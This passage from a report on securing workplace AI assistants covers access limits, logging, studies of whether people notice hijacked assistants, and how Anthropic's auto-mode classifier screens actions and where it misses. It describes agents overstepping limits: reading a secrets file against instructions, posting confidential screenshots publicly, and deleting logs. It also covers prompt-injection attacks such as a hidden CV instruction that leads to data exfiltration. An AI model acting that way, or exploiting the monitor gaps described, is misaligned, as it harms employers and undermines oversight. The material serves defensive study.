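The same guidance recommends a register of agents, each with its own identity and a role that limits what it can do. The company regularly compares the register with the agents that are running and refuses access to any that aren't listed. That would catch an assistant still running after its pilot has ended and its owner has changed jobs. A separate identity lets the company restrict or stop an assistant without affecting an employee's access, though it doesn't make an injection less likely to work.

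Access should also be short-lived. Suppose an agent needs the invoice system for ten minutes a day. A thief who stole a permanent password could use the system at any hour, but a credential that works only for those ten minutes would be useless to the thief for more than 99% of the day. Short-lived access does little against an injection in an invoice, however, because the agent reads the invoice while its access is valid. OpenAI points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there, so the organisation also has to limit the agent's actions.

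A short expiry also achieves little if the software checks permissions only when the agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imaginary customer service agent that keeps relying on an old check after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The directorate recommends checking permissions again for every request, and refers readers to NIST's guidance on "zero trust", which follows the same principle.

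### Where it can send data

In August, the NCSC advised blocking higher-risk agents' network connections by default where possible and allowing only those the task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If the attacker's server isn't on the approved list, the agent can't send data directly to it, whatever the model outputs.

Approved lists can still fail. ForcedLeak used a lapsed address that was still on the list, and a company using Copilot could hardly block the Microsoft services that EchoLeak and two of the ReLeak routes used. Organisations should therefore check their lists regularly and approve specific accounts and recipients where possible, because approving a whole website or service is usually too broad. For example, it is much safer to approve the organisation's own storage area than the company that hosts it.

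An employer can enforce a list like this on agents that run on its own computers. It has much less control over a hosted assistant, which may send data from the vendor's servers. DIGIT notes that the NCSC wrote its interim advice primarily for organisations that build the environments in which agents run, so a buyer will have to ask the supplier about some of it. If the product allows it, the buyer can still turn off features that could let data out, such as web images, outgoing mail, file creation and code execution. Losing code execution will probably matter little to an HR department, but it will affect a finance team that uses it to analyse spreadsheets.

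### Logs and the off switch

Without logs, a company may never learn what it lost in an attack, though logs don't stop the attack itself. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include everything the model receives and produces and every tool call. He expects most attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls could give an early warning. This warning won't work against attackers who practise on their own subscription.

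An agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. Someone asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. They also admit that full logs of agents' actions are long and repetitive, so a company has to plan who will read them.

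The NCSC wants companies to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. In a May blog post that New Business reprinted, the agency asks companies to decide, before connecting an agent to real data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who has the authority to stop it.

A realistic drill would show whether the arrangement works. In the drill, the person on duty disables the assistant's identity, cancels its credentials and open sessions, and checks that scheduled jobs and connectors have stopped. Closing the chat window or cancelling the licence may leave a working credential behind. If the assistant uses an employee's own sign-in, the company may have to lock the employee out as well, and staff will hesitate to do that when, for example, the employee is a finance director at the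 end of the quarter. The Isle of Man's centre recommends that, after a real incident, organisations replace the assistant's credentials and review its access before turning it back on.

### Leaks without an attacker

Narrow access also limits ordinary mistakes. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. When it couldn't find its configuration file, it read all the variables on the computer, where developers often keep passwords. It also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions, and the leaked material included credentials for HR systems.

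No outsider had tricked it. It needed one setting and, fairly naturally, read everything in the place where the setting might be. If that computer had held only passwords for a test system, the same mistake would have exposed little of value.

Removing an agent's access to a file is safer than telling the agent not to read it. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a developer whose instruction file told Claude not to read the file that held his passwords. Claude read it anyway, and the contents went to the company that runs the model. A careful company would replace the passwords, even though they were not made public.

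That was one person's experience, but a small test by the programmer Kevin Roleke suggests it is common. He put realistic fake passwords and keys into six software projects, asked coding agents to look around and help set up each project, and recorded everything they sent to Anthropic or OpenAI. Every agent sent at least one secret per project on every run. His request practically invited the agents to open configuration files, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in other work. It does suggest that any secret a coding agent can access may end up in its context during normal use.

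Agents have also made confidential material public. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, describes research by Glow Labs into developers at more than 300 organisations. The developers had asked agents to show that a change to a screen worked. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, accepted images for a review only through a web browser, but the agents worked by typed command. Some agents therefore posted the screenshots in public repositories (project folders). At one manufacturer, the screenshots showed a utility company's billing records.

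A list of permitted destinations that allowed all of GitHub would not have helped, because the agents were supposed to use GitHub. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, where the employer's security team was unlikely to look. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's August advice is to include every key and signed-in session available to an agent when assessing the damage it could do. By that standard, an employee's personal account on a work laptop is one of the agent's permissions, even though no administrator granted it. An agent with only a company account and no right to create public repositories could not have done this.

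Mistakes can also spread. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

Even a security feature can leak secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Claude Code stored secrets in a settings file when users told it to stop asking about a command. Some developers then published the file with their code. Apiiro, a security company, found 1,122 secrets in such files on public sites, and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of the code and saved chat transcripts. Organisations that follow David C's advice on logging face a similar risk, because a full record of an assistant's work contains whatever confidential material the assistant read. That record needs access limits and its own deletion date.

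These counts cover cases researchers found in public, with no total to compare them with, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. The cases also involve programmers' agents, which have unusually free access to a computer. But an office assistant searching a folder of contracts for one figure could make the same kind of mistake.

### An HR assistant, before and after

Suppose a company with 400 employees wants an assistant to help its HR department assess job applicants and answer questions about staff. The two versions below are invented. A busy department might set up the permissive version in an afternoon. The restricted version uses two assistants.

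| | Permissive | Restricted | What HR loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | One assistant reads the recruitment inbox and all 400 personnel files | One assistant reads a single CV and the job description; the other reads one employee's file | Questions about all staff, such as who has first-aid training; comparing a job offer with current pay |
| Outside material | Any email, attachment or web page | The CV only | Checks of applicants' online portfolios |
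| Tools | Sends mail and edits staff records | Reads and drafts only | Automatic replies and updates |
| Credentials | A shared HR account with a permanent password | A separate identity for each assistant; access ends with the vacancy or case | Time spent opening each case |
| Destinations | Any address, plus web images and links | Plain text on the HR officer's screen | Direct delivery to managers |
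| Logs | Which files it opened | Prompts, sources and answers, with limited access | Storage, and some of the officers' privacy |

Suppose an applicant sends a CV with a hidden instruction, as in the NCSC's example, and an officer asks the assistant for a shortlist. If the assistant has permissive access and the model obeys the instruction, it can search 400 personnel files, email what it finds to the applicant and change staff records. With restricted access, the assistant that reads the CV can't search personnel files or send anything. Under David C's rule, it also can't see other applicants' CVs, because the applicant has no right to read them.

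The restricted assistant can still give that CV an undeserved high score, because it has to assess the CV and its only evidence is text that the applicant wrote. The officer could ask for the extracted text next to the score. A line that was invisible in the original document would then be easy to see, but only if somebody read the text.

The separation also weakens when the company hires someone, because the new employee's CV goes into their personnel file and puts an outsider's text in the confidential store. References and doctors' letters do the same. HR could keep such documents in a folder that the personnel assistant can't open, and copy across only the facts it needs. If one reaches the assistant anyway, the assistant can still read only that employee's file and can't send it anywhere.

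Most of the lost functions are tolerable. Replying by hand to 200 applicants for a vacancy takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. The payroll system can probably produce a pay comparison without any AI. Losing the ability to ask questions about all staff matters more, because an assistant saves the most searching on these. HR might reasonably give the personnel assistant a short table of staff qualifications to read, without giving it access to the rest of everyone's files.

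A strict reading of the official guidance would rule out even the restricted personnel assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and personnel files are sensitive. A company could argue that the advice doesn't apply to the restricted version, which is barely an agent because it just reads one file and writes an answer, but it couldn't argue the same for the permissive version.

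## Do employees notice a hijacked assistant or refuse a dangerous action?

Several safeguards, including Meta's Rule of Two and CaMeL, can depend on a person's approval. The person might notice that the assistant's work looks wrong, or refuse to approve a harmful action.

In the largest experiment on each question, people usually failed to notice a hijacked assistant or refuse a dangerous action. People given only a one-time notice sensed something wrong with a hijacked assistant 8.6% of the time. In the other experiment, 13.6% of paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. People did considerably better in smaller experiments that gave them fewer decisions and clearer information, so the prompts shown to users are at least part of the problem.

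### The HAT-Lab study

For *Are You Sure?* (February 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and paid 303 people to work in it for about 40 minutes. Each person did three of nine tasks with an AI assistant that the researchers had compromised. One task was to choose the best job candidate, and hidden text in a CV made the assistant favour that candidate. In another, participants managed a mailbox while the assistant sent personal details to an outsider and deleted the evidence. The remaining tasks ranged from writing cover letters to preparing a medical report. The researchers classed five of the attacks as indirect prompt injections, and the other four tampered with the assistant's memory or tools.

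Participants didn't know that the study was about security. The questionnaire asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's output, and they could answer yes, no or unsure. Each person had one of three kinds of warning:

| | One-time notice | Constant reminder | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the participant saw | A disclaimer at the start | An icon and warning with every answer | A box that halted work when output looked suspicious |
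| Noticed something | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Technical professionals only | 6.8% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Everyone else | 9.6% | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| People in the group, according to the methods | 101 | 103 | 99 |
| People in the group, according to the results | 183 | 60 | 60 |

Even the 8.6% figure is generous, because it counts "unsure" as noticing. Only 2.7% correctly described what had happened. That 2.7% seems to apply to people given the one-time notice, and the equivalent for the interrupting alert seems to be 17.2%, but the paper labels the two figures inconsistently.

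Every group got a warning, so the study can't show how people do without one. The one-time notice was probably close to no warning, since only 24% of the people who got it noticed it. More seriously, Li and colleagues report no comparison with an uncompromised assistant. Some people would presumably answer "unsure" about good work, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the 8.6% was real detection. The interrupting alert also told people that something looked suspicious, so some of them may have been repeating what they had just read. Even so, three-quarters of the answers reported nothing odd.

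The methods section describes random assignment to three nearly equal groups, but the results table has one group three times the size of the others, and the paper doesn't explain the change. The percentages fit the results table better. For example, the rates for single jobs with the interrupting alert include 15%, 40% and 50%, which correspond to whole numbers of people if 60 people were split evenly among three jobs. If assignment was not random, some of the difference between warnings may come from who was in each group. The gap between the constant reminder and the interrupting alert is also small enough to be due to chance with either set of group sizes.

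The percentages are probably shares of jobs, not people. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which makes sense if this includes everyone who noticed one in any of their three jobs.

### Does technical knowledge help?

Technical professionals were slightly less likely than other participants to notice the attacks under all three warnings. When the assistant recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals shown the one-time notice spotted the problem, compared with 8.1% of other participants. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They think experts focused on the quality of the assistant's work, which they knew how to judge, and trusted the way it had produced that work.

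That may be right, but the gaps are only three or four percentage points, the results table includes no significance test, and one of the groups had just 21 professionals. The figures are stronger evidence that technical staff have no advantage than that they do worse. Confidence didn't help either. People who felt sure they could spot an AI system's mistakes noticed 8.0% of the attacks, compared with 8.9% for those who felt less sure.

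Li and colleagues conclude that a sceptical "security mindset" protects people. Those who noticed an attack did start with slightly less trust in AI, at 3.68 on a five-point scale against 3.96 for those who didn't. People who rated the assistant's output as inconsistent with what they expected noticed 24.3% of attacks, while the rest noticed 6.9%. This is the most striking result, but it is less convincing because people gave the rating after the task, and someone who has just spotted a mistake will naturally give a low one.

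Skill does seem to help people find ordinary errors in their own field. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a series of tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks missed, and participants had been told that those checks covered only the basics. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. The six self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs and the seven self-described advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

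The two studies are compatible because nobody had attacked the agent in that experiment. An accountant may be good at finding a wrong total but not suspect that the supplier who sent the invoice has been instructing the assistant. Programmers were also usually confident when they missed the fault, rating their confidence in the result at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases.

### Does being fooled teach caution?

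Li and colleagues suggest using simulated attacks as training, in a "security flight simulator". As evidence, they report that over 90% of users who noticed an attack after a constant reminder or an interrupting alert said they would be more cautious in future. This figure leaves out most of the users who were fooled, who are the ones who need the training. The paper's introduction describes the group as users who were deceived, but the detailed results support the abstract, which describes them as users who perceived risks.

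Whichever group the 90% figure describes, it is self-reported. Participants answered the question about future caution in the final survey, after the questionnaire for each job had revealed the attack. Most people who have just learned that an assistant tricked them will say they plan to be more careful. The researchers didn't test anyone again later.

Dissanayake and colleagues observed how programmers behaved after a bad experience, though it was a visible software failure, not an attack. Programmers fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that one good result may be enough for the caution to wear off. Over the whole experiment, people did no better after a visible failure than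 before it.

Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the next three, and their success with hidden faults rose from 28% to 51%. They may have learned to check more carefully, or just got used to the tasks. In an office, an employee who misses an injection usually gets no such feedback, because nothing visibly fails.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger experiment that tested whether people refuse a dangerous action, rather than whether they notice a hijacked assistant. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and the dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

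Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic put the same commands to auto mode's automated classifier, which blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. If either had been able to veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The remaining 110 would have got past both.

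About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the difference, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner, so the later group may include more of them.

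The testers had little reason to care, because the projects weren't theirs and they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything. A developer with a year's work on the computer might read more closely, but might also be in more of a hurry. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would each have refused, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

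Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions were real work, but users chose the mode themselves and may well use manual approval for their riskier projects. The harm was also graded by another model.

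### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving without reading that people develop when prompts come too often. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that doesn't by itself show approval fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. It is more informative that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. They are evidently willing to say no when they understand what the agent is proposing and have an opinion about it, though many of those rejections must be about how to do the job rather than about safety.

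Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one said that careful reading would "defeat the point of being faster". These answers are self-reported, so careless approval is probably more common than they suggest.

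Approval prompts are often hard to understand because they typically show a command but not its effect. A user who approves a request to run a short setup script, for instance, approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed.

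Asking users to approve more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in a session and one of them, near the end, is dangerous. If the user has to approve all 60, they will refuse the dangerous one about 5% of the time, going by Anthropic's figures. If software picks ten for the user to check and lets the rest through, they will refuse the dangerous one about 17% of the time when it is among the ten. The short list is therefore safer as long as the software includes the dangerous action more than about 30% of the time (5 ÷ 17). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model, but that is also a calculation rather than a trial with people.

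In an experiment with fewer prompts, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the job required.

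There are several likely reasons why 60% is so much higher than 13.6%. The prompts were in plain language and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were ones people should have refused, which gave them reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers met one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. The actions also differed in how objectionable they were. While 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport unasked, only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

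People who set rules in advance did worse than people who decided on each action case by case, though Yan had expected the opposite. The rule-setters could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group. The reason isn't clear, but having made a rule may have felt like enough protection.

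### How auto mode's classifier decides

If people can't review everything an assistant does, software has to review most of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier, itself an LLM, that does this. The agent may read and search files, and edit those in its current project, without any check. Actions with more potential for harm, such as shell commands and website requests, go to the classifier.

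The classifier works in two stages, starting with a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking. Most actions pass and go ahead. Those that don't get a second, longer check against a list of things to block (destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security, interfering with other people's work), then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The classifier treats anything the agent does on its own initiative as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up" some old files doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them from a shared server.

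When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and prompts the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages, files and emails the agent has retrieved, because an attacker's instructions in that text could mislead the classifier as well as the agent. It usually doesn't need the retrieved text to detect a dangerous action. If instructions in a file cause the agent to send passwords to a website the user never mentioned, the classifier can flag the tool call without knowing what prompted it. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations, since they might lead the classifier to approve the action. A separate filter scans the retrieved text and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

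However, the classifier can't identify where a detail came from. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Anna's email, the classifier receives the request and an address but can't compare that address with the email. CaMeL at least records that such an address came from an untrusted source.

Anthropic published the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
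|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked by mistake | 0.4% |
| Real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed | 5.7% |

The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage removes most of these false alarms but also lets more real dangers through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

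Anthropic describes auto mode as a big improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every prompt. The company doesn't offer it as a replacement for careful human review of important systems. The August experiment suggests that few people read every prompt that carefully, but some do, and some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had said no.

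An outside test from November 2026 produced worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files, without stating all the limits. Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of the 24 actions that went too far and blocked 19 of the 52 that were fine. It was also inconsistent, letting through 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three tests. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code let through 93% and 80% of the actions that went too far.

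But the checkers had little chance of getting these right, because in 132 of the 143 cases across the three products, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, the share of these actions that Claude Code's classifier missed fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the jobs with the limits stated, they attempted no actions outside those limits in 384 runs.

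The researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so a real user's sentence would be less complete. The agents also took the out-of-scope actions on their own, with no attacker involved. Still, writing one sentence at the start takes much less effort than answering 50 prompts, and people write it while they are still thinking about the job.

### What makes a warning work

In HAT-Lab, the benefit of an interrupting alert depended heavily on the task. With the alert, the share of people who noticed an attack rose from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9% to 15% for the mailbox and from 8% to 15% for a travel booking. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Anyone can reread a letter, but you have to search a mailbox to find out what an assistant has done there, and in this case the assistant had deleted the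 evidence. The numbers are rough because there were about 20 people per task, but the explanation is plausible.

Warnings that people can't act on may even do harm. Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminders or alerts often trusted AI more afterwards. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what an approval prompt should contain. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks for approval to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

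They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
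| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Going from the log to the one-sentence consequence saved some time, but any further improvement is statistically uncertain and could be nil. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had nothing else to do and half the requests they saw were unsafe.

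A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that an agent gives of its work and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's method looked reasonable. A reasonable method doesn't rule out hijacking, because a hijacked assistant can apply one to an attacker's data.

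### Which decisions to give a person

These results suggest that assistants should ask employees to approve only a few actions. At 33 seconds each, answering a hundred well-designed prompts a day would take an employee 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up. Answering five would take less than three minutes. The other 95 actions would need a fixed rule, a classifier, or permissions so narrow that a mistake does little damage.

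The five should be actions that are serious and hard to undo, such as paying a new account, sending a document outside the company, deleting records permanently, publishing something or giving someone access. People already seem inclined to focus on these. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked harder at requests to change or delete things or gain extra privileges. Anthropic is confident in auto mode but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

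Seriousness isn't enough if the employee can't judge the request. Suppose an assistant asks to pay a supplier's invoice of £18,000. A prompt that gives only the supplier's name and the amount makes it easy to approve the payment without checking. A better prompt would show that the account number differs from the one in the company's records and came from an email that arrived this morning. The employee then knows what to check, and can ring the supplier on a number the company already had rather than one from the assistant, which may have come from the attacker.

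It is also worth showing users the agent's plan, because people often reject plans. However, the user normally approves the plan before the agent has read the attacker's email. An injection can then change what the agent does, unless software holds the agent to the approved steps, as CaMeL does.

Approval prompts don't help against attacks that never trigger them. In EchoLeak, for instance, the employee had nothing to approve and very little to notice, so an employer can't reasonably expect even attentive staff to catch such an attack.

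## Does staff training reduce AI-related security incidents?

Nobody knows whether staff training reduces AI-related security incidents, because no published controlled trial appears to have compared the number of incidents among trained and untrained employees. The nearest strong evidence concerns phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into clicking a link or giving away a password. In three large randomised trials, phishing training ranged from slightly better to slightly worse than no training.

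### What could the employee have done differently?

An employee who pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account is using shadow AI, an AI tool the employer has not approved. They know what the text is and chose the tool without being deceived, so training that explains the rule and names an approved alternative has a fair chance of helping.

Deciding how much access to give an assistant is also a choice, but a harder one to get right. Someone who connects an assistant to their mailbox has to imagine what a stranger's email might make it do months later. Training could explain this risk. An employer can also let only administrators add connectors, so that far fewer people need that training.

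A zero-click attack such as ReLeak involves no mistake by the employee, so the only behaviour training could change is whether they use the assistant at all.

Other injections give the employee a chance to intervene, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. Nobody retested the HAT-Lab participants who said they would be more careful.

A company that counts all of these as "AI incidents" could badly misjudge its training. Suppose it had 100 incidents last year, 80 involving pasted data and 20 involving zero-click attacks. A course that halved the pasting incidents would cut the total by 40%. If 20 had involved pasted data and 80 zero-click attacks, the same course would cut the total by 10% and look like a failure.

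### How often do people take these risks?

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed British adults in June and July 2024. It screened 3,270 people and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least once a week, 601 of them at work.

Of those 601, 39% had given a chatbot material that someone else had created, and 24% had connected one to another program, such as their calendar or email. Twelve per cent had done both, so an outsider's text can reach an assistant that has access to other programs. Little of this is misconduct that training should stop, since reading other people's documents is much of what an assistant is for.

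Among respondents, 29% said they didn't use a chatbot with sensitive information at work, 22% said they always edited it out and 19% said they never edited it out. That 19% is about a quarter of the people who didn't rule out using a chatbot with sensitive information.

Training could easily correct some of the ignorance the survey found. In the full sample, 54% didn't know that a provider might use their text to improve its models, and 76% weren't sure whether they could opt out. But knowing more may not change what people do. Neither self-rated technical skill nor concern about privacy predicted who connected a chatbot to other programs at work. The only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. One of the privacy-concern questions did help predict who usually edited out sensitive information.

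The survey relies on people's own accounts, and some respondents won't have noticed or admitted what they shared. It also predates most workplace agents, so the share of people who have connected a chatbot to another program is probably higher now than the 24% reported.

Companies that sell AI and security products have published more alarming figures. Dataconomy's *57 percent of employees expose sensitive data to genai* (2025) covers a TELUS Digital survey in which 22% of employees whose company provided an AI assistant still used personal accounts. According to People Matters, LayerX Security found that 71.6% of access to generative AI went through personal accounts and browsers that the employer didn't manage. The figures don't conflict, because TELUS Digital counted employees who had a company assistant, while LayerX counted uses of AI, whether or not the company offered one. Neither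 figure compares trained and untrained employees.

In a survey by Metomic, a data security company, 91% of respondents believed their staff training was successful, although 68% of organisations had leaked data through employees' use of AI tools (Sutherland, 2025, *68% of Organizations Experienced Data Leakage From Employee AI Usage*). If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 59% believed their training was successful but had still had a leak.

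The same organisations might have leaked more without the training, so the survey does not show that the training failed. It is better evidence that a manager's confidence in a course is a poor guide to whether the course works.

### Studies that come close

*TrainShield* (Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that teaches people at the moment they take a risk. For instance, if someone tries to send a card number, bank account number or email address to a chatbot, the extension blocks the message and shows a short quiz written by an LLM. The user can then delete the sensitive part or send the message anyway.

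In a study by Pizzenti and colleagues, eighteen people used the extension for about two weeks. They rated its effect on their awareness of risk at 4.2 out of 5 and generally preferred it to conventional training. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone shared less data, and the researchers say it can't show a change in behaviour. Even a much larger trial would need to separate the effect of teaching users from the effect of blocking their messages, because the extension does both. The extension also looks for recognisable patterns of characters, so it would miss a confidential contract that contained none of them.

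Companies have shown that they can run randomised trials of AI training when the aim is productivity. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 study of 388 employees at the retailer Gap, compared two kinds of training in using Microsoft Copilot. It measured the quality of the documents people produced, their experience and their beliefs about AI, but no security outcomes.

*Disclose with Care* (2026) tested software, rather than training, as a way to reduce the personal information people give a chatbot. Its 188 participants answered a chatbot's questions on a sensitive topic and could then revise the transcript. Those who had an AI editing aid disclosed less personal data, and their answers remained as useful to the researchers. It wasn't a workplace study, but it suggests that employers can help people remove sensitive data as well as telling them to.

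### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed phishing trial, which took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten.

The organisation randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page of advice or a series of questions, and it was either general or about the email that contained the link. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error page.

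On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. Ho and colleagues report the difference as "1.7%", meaning 1.7 percentage points before rounding, or about 17 fewer clicks per thousand emails. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training. The effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

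Training makes even less difference to the attacker, since one click may be enough. If a phishing email reaches 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% if they are untrained and 92% if they are trained.

The wording of the email affected click rates much more than the training did. In the trial, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. A company can therefore make its training look more effective than it is by switching to test emails that are easier to spot. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

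Few people received much training. Those who didn't click in a given month got no lesson, and most of those who did click spent little time on it. More than three-quarters of sessions lasted under a minute, and people completed the lesson in only 24%. Depending on the type of lesson, people appeared to close the page immediately in 37–51% of sessions, though software that blocks the page's timer may explain some of these. People completed first lessons no more often than later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason for the low completion rate.

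### Did the people who finished learn more?

In the trial's most hopeful result, employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had received one without completing it. But the trial did not randomly assign employees to complete the lesson, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues reasonably reply that if careful people simply finish more lessons, those who completed the static page of advice should have done better too. Instead, each additional static lesson that someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of a later click.

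That doesn't quite settle the question, because the two kinds of lesson select people differently. People could finish the static lesson by clicking a button at the bottom of the page, but had to answer all the questions to finish the interactive one. They completed 33% of the general static lessons and only 16% of the general interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive lessons may have been a more unusual group. Selection also explains the extra risk among people who completed several static lessons, since people received several only if they kept clicking on phishing emails.

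The obvious way to test training would be to make everyone finish it. UC San Diego Health's compulsory annual course offers a little evidence, though not from a randomised comparison. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently staff had completed the course and whether they clicked phishing links. Almost all staff had taken it at some point, so the result can't show how people who had never taken it would behave. It does count against the idea that the course gives strong protection that wears off over the year.

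### The trials in Switzerland and at a financial firm

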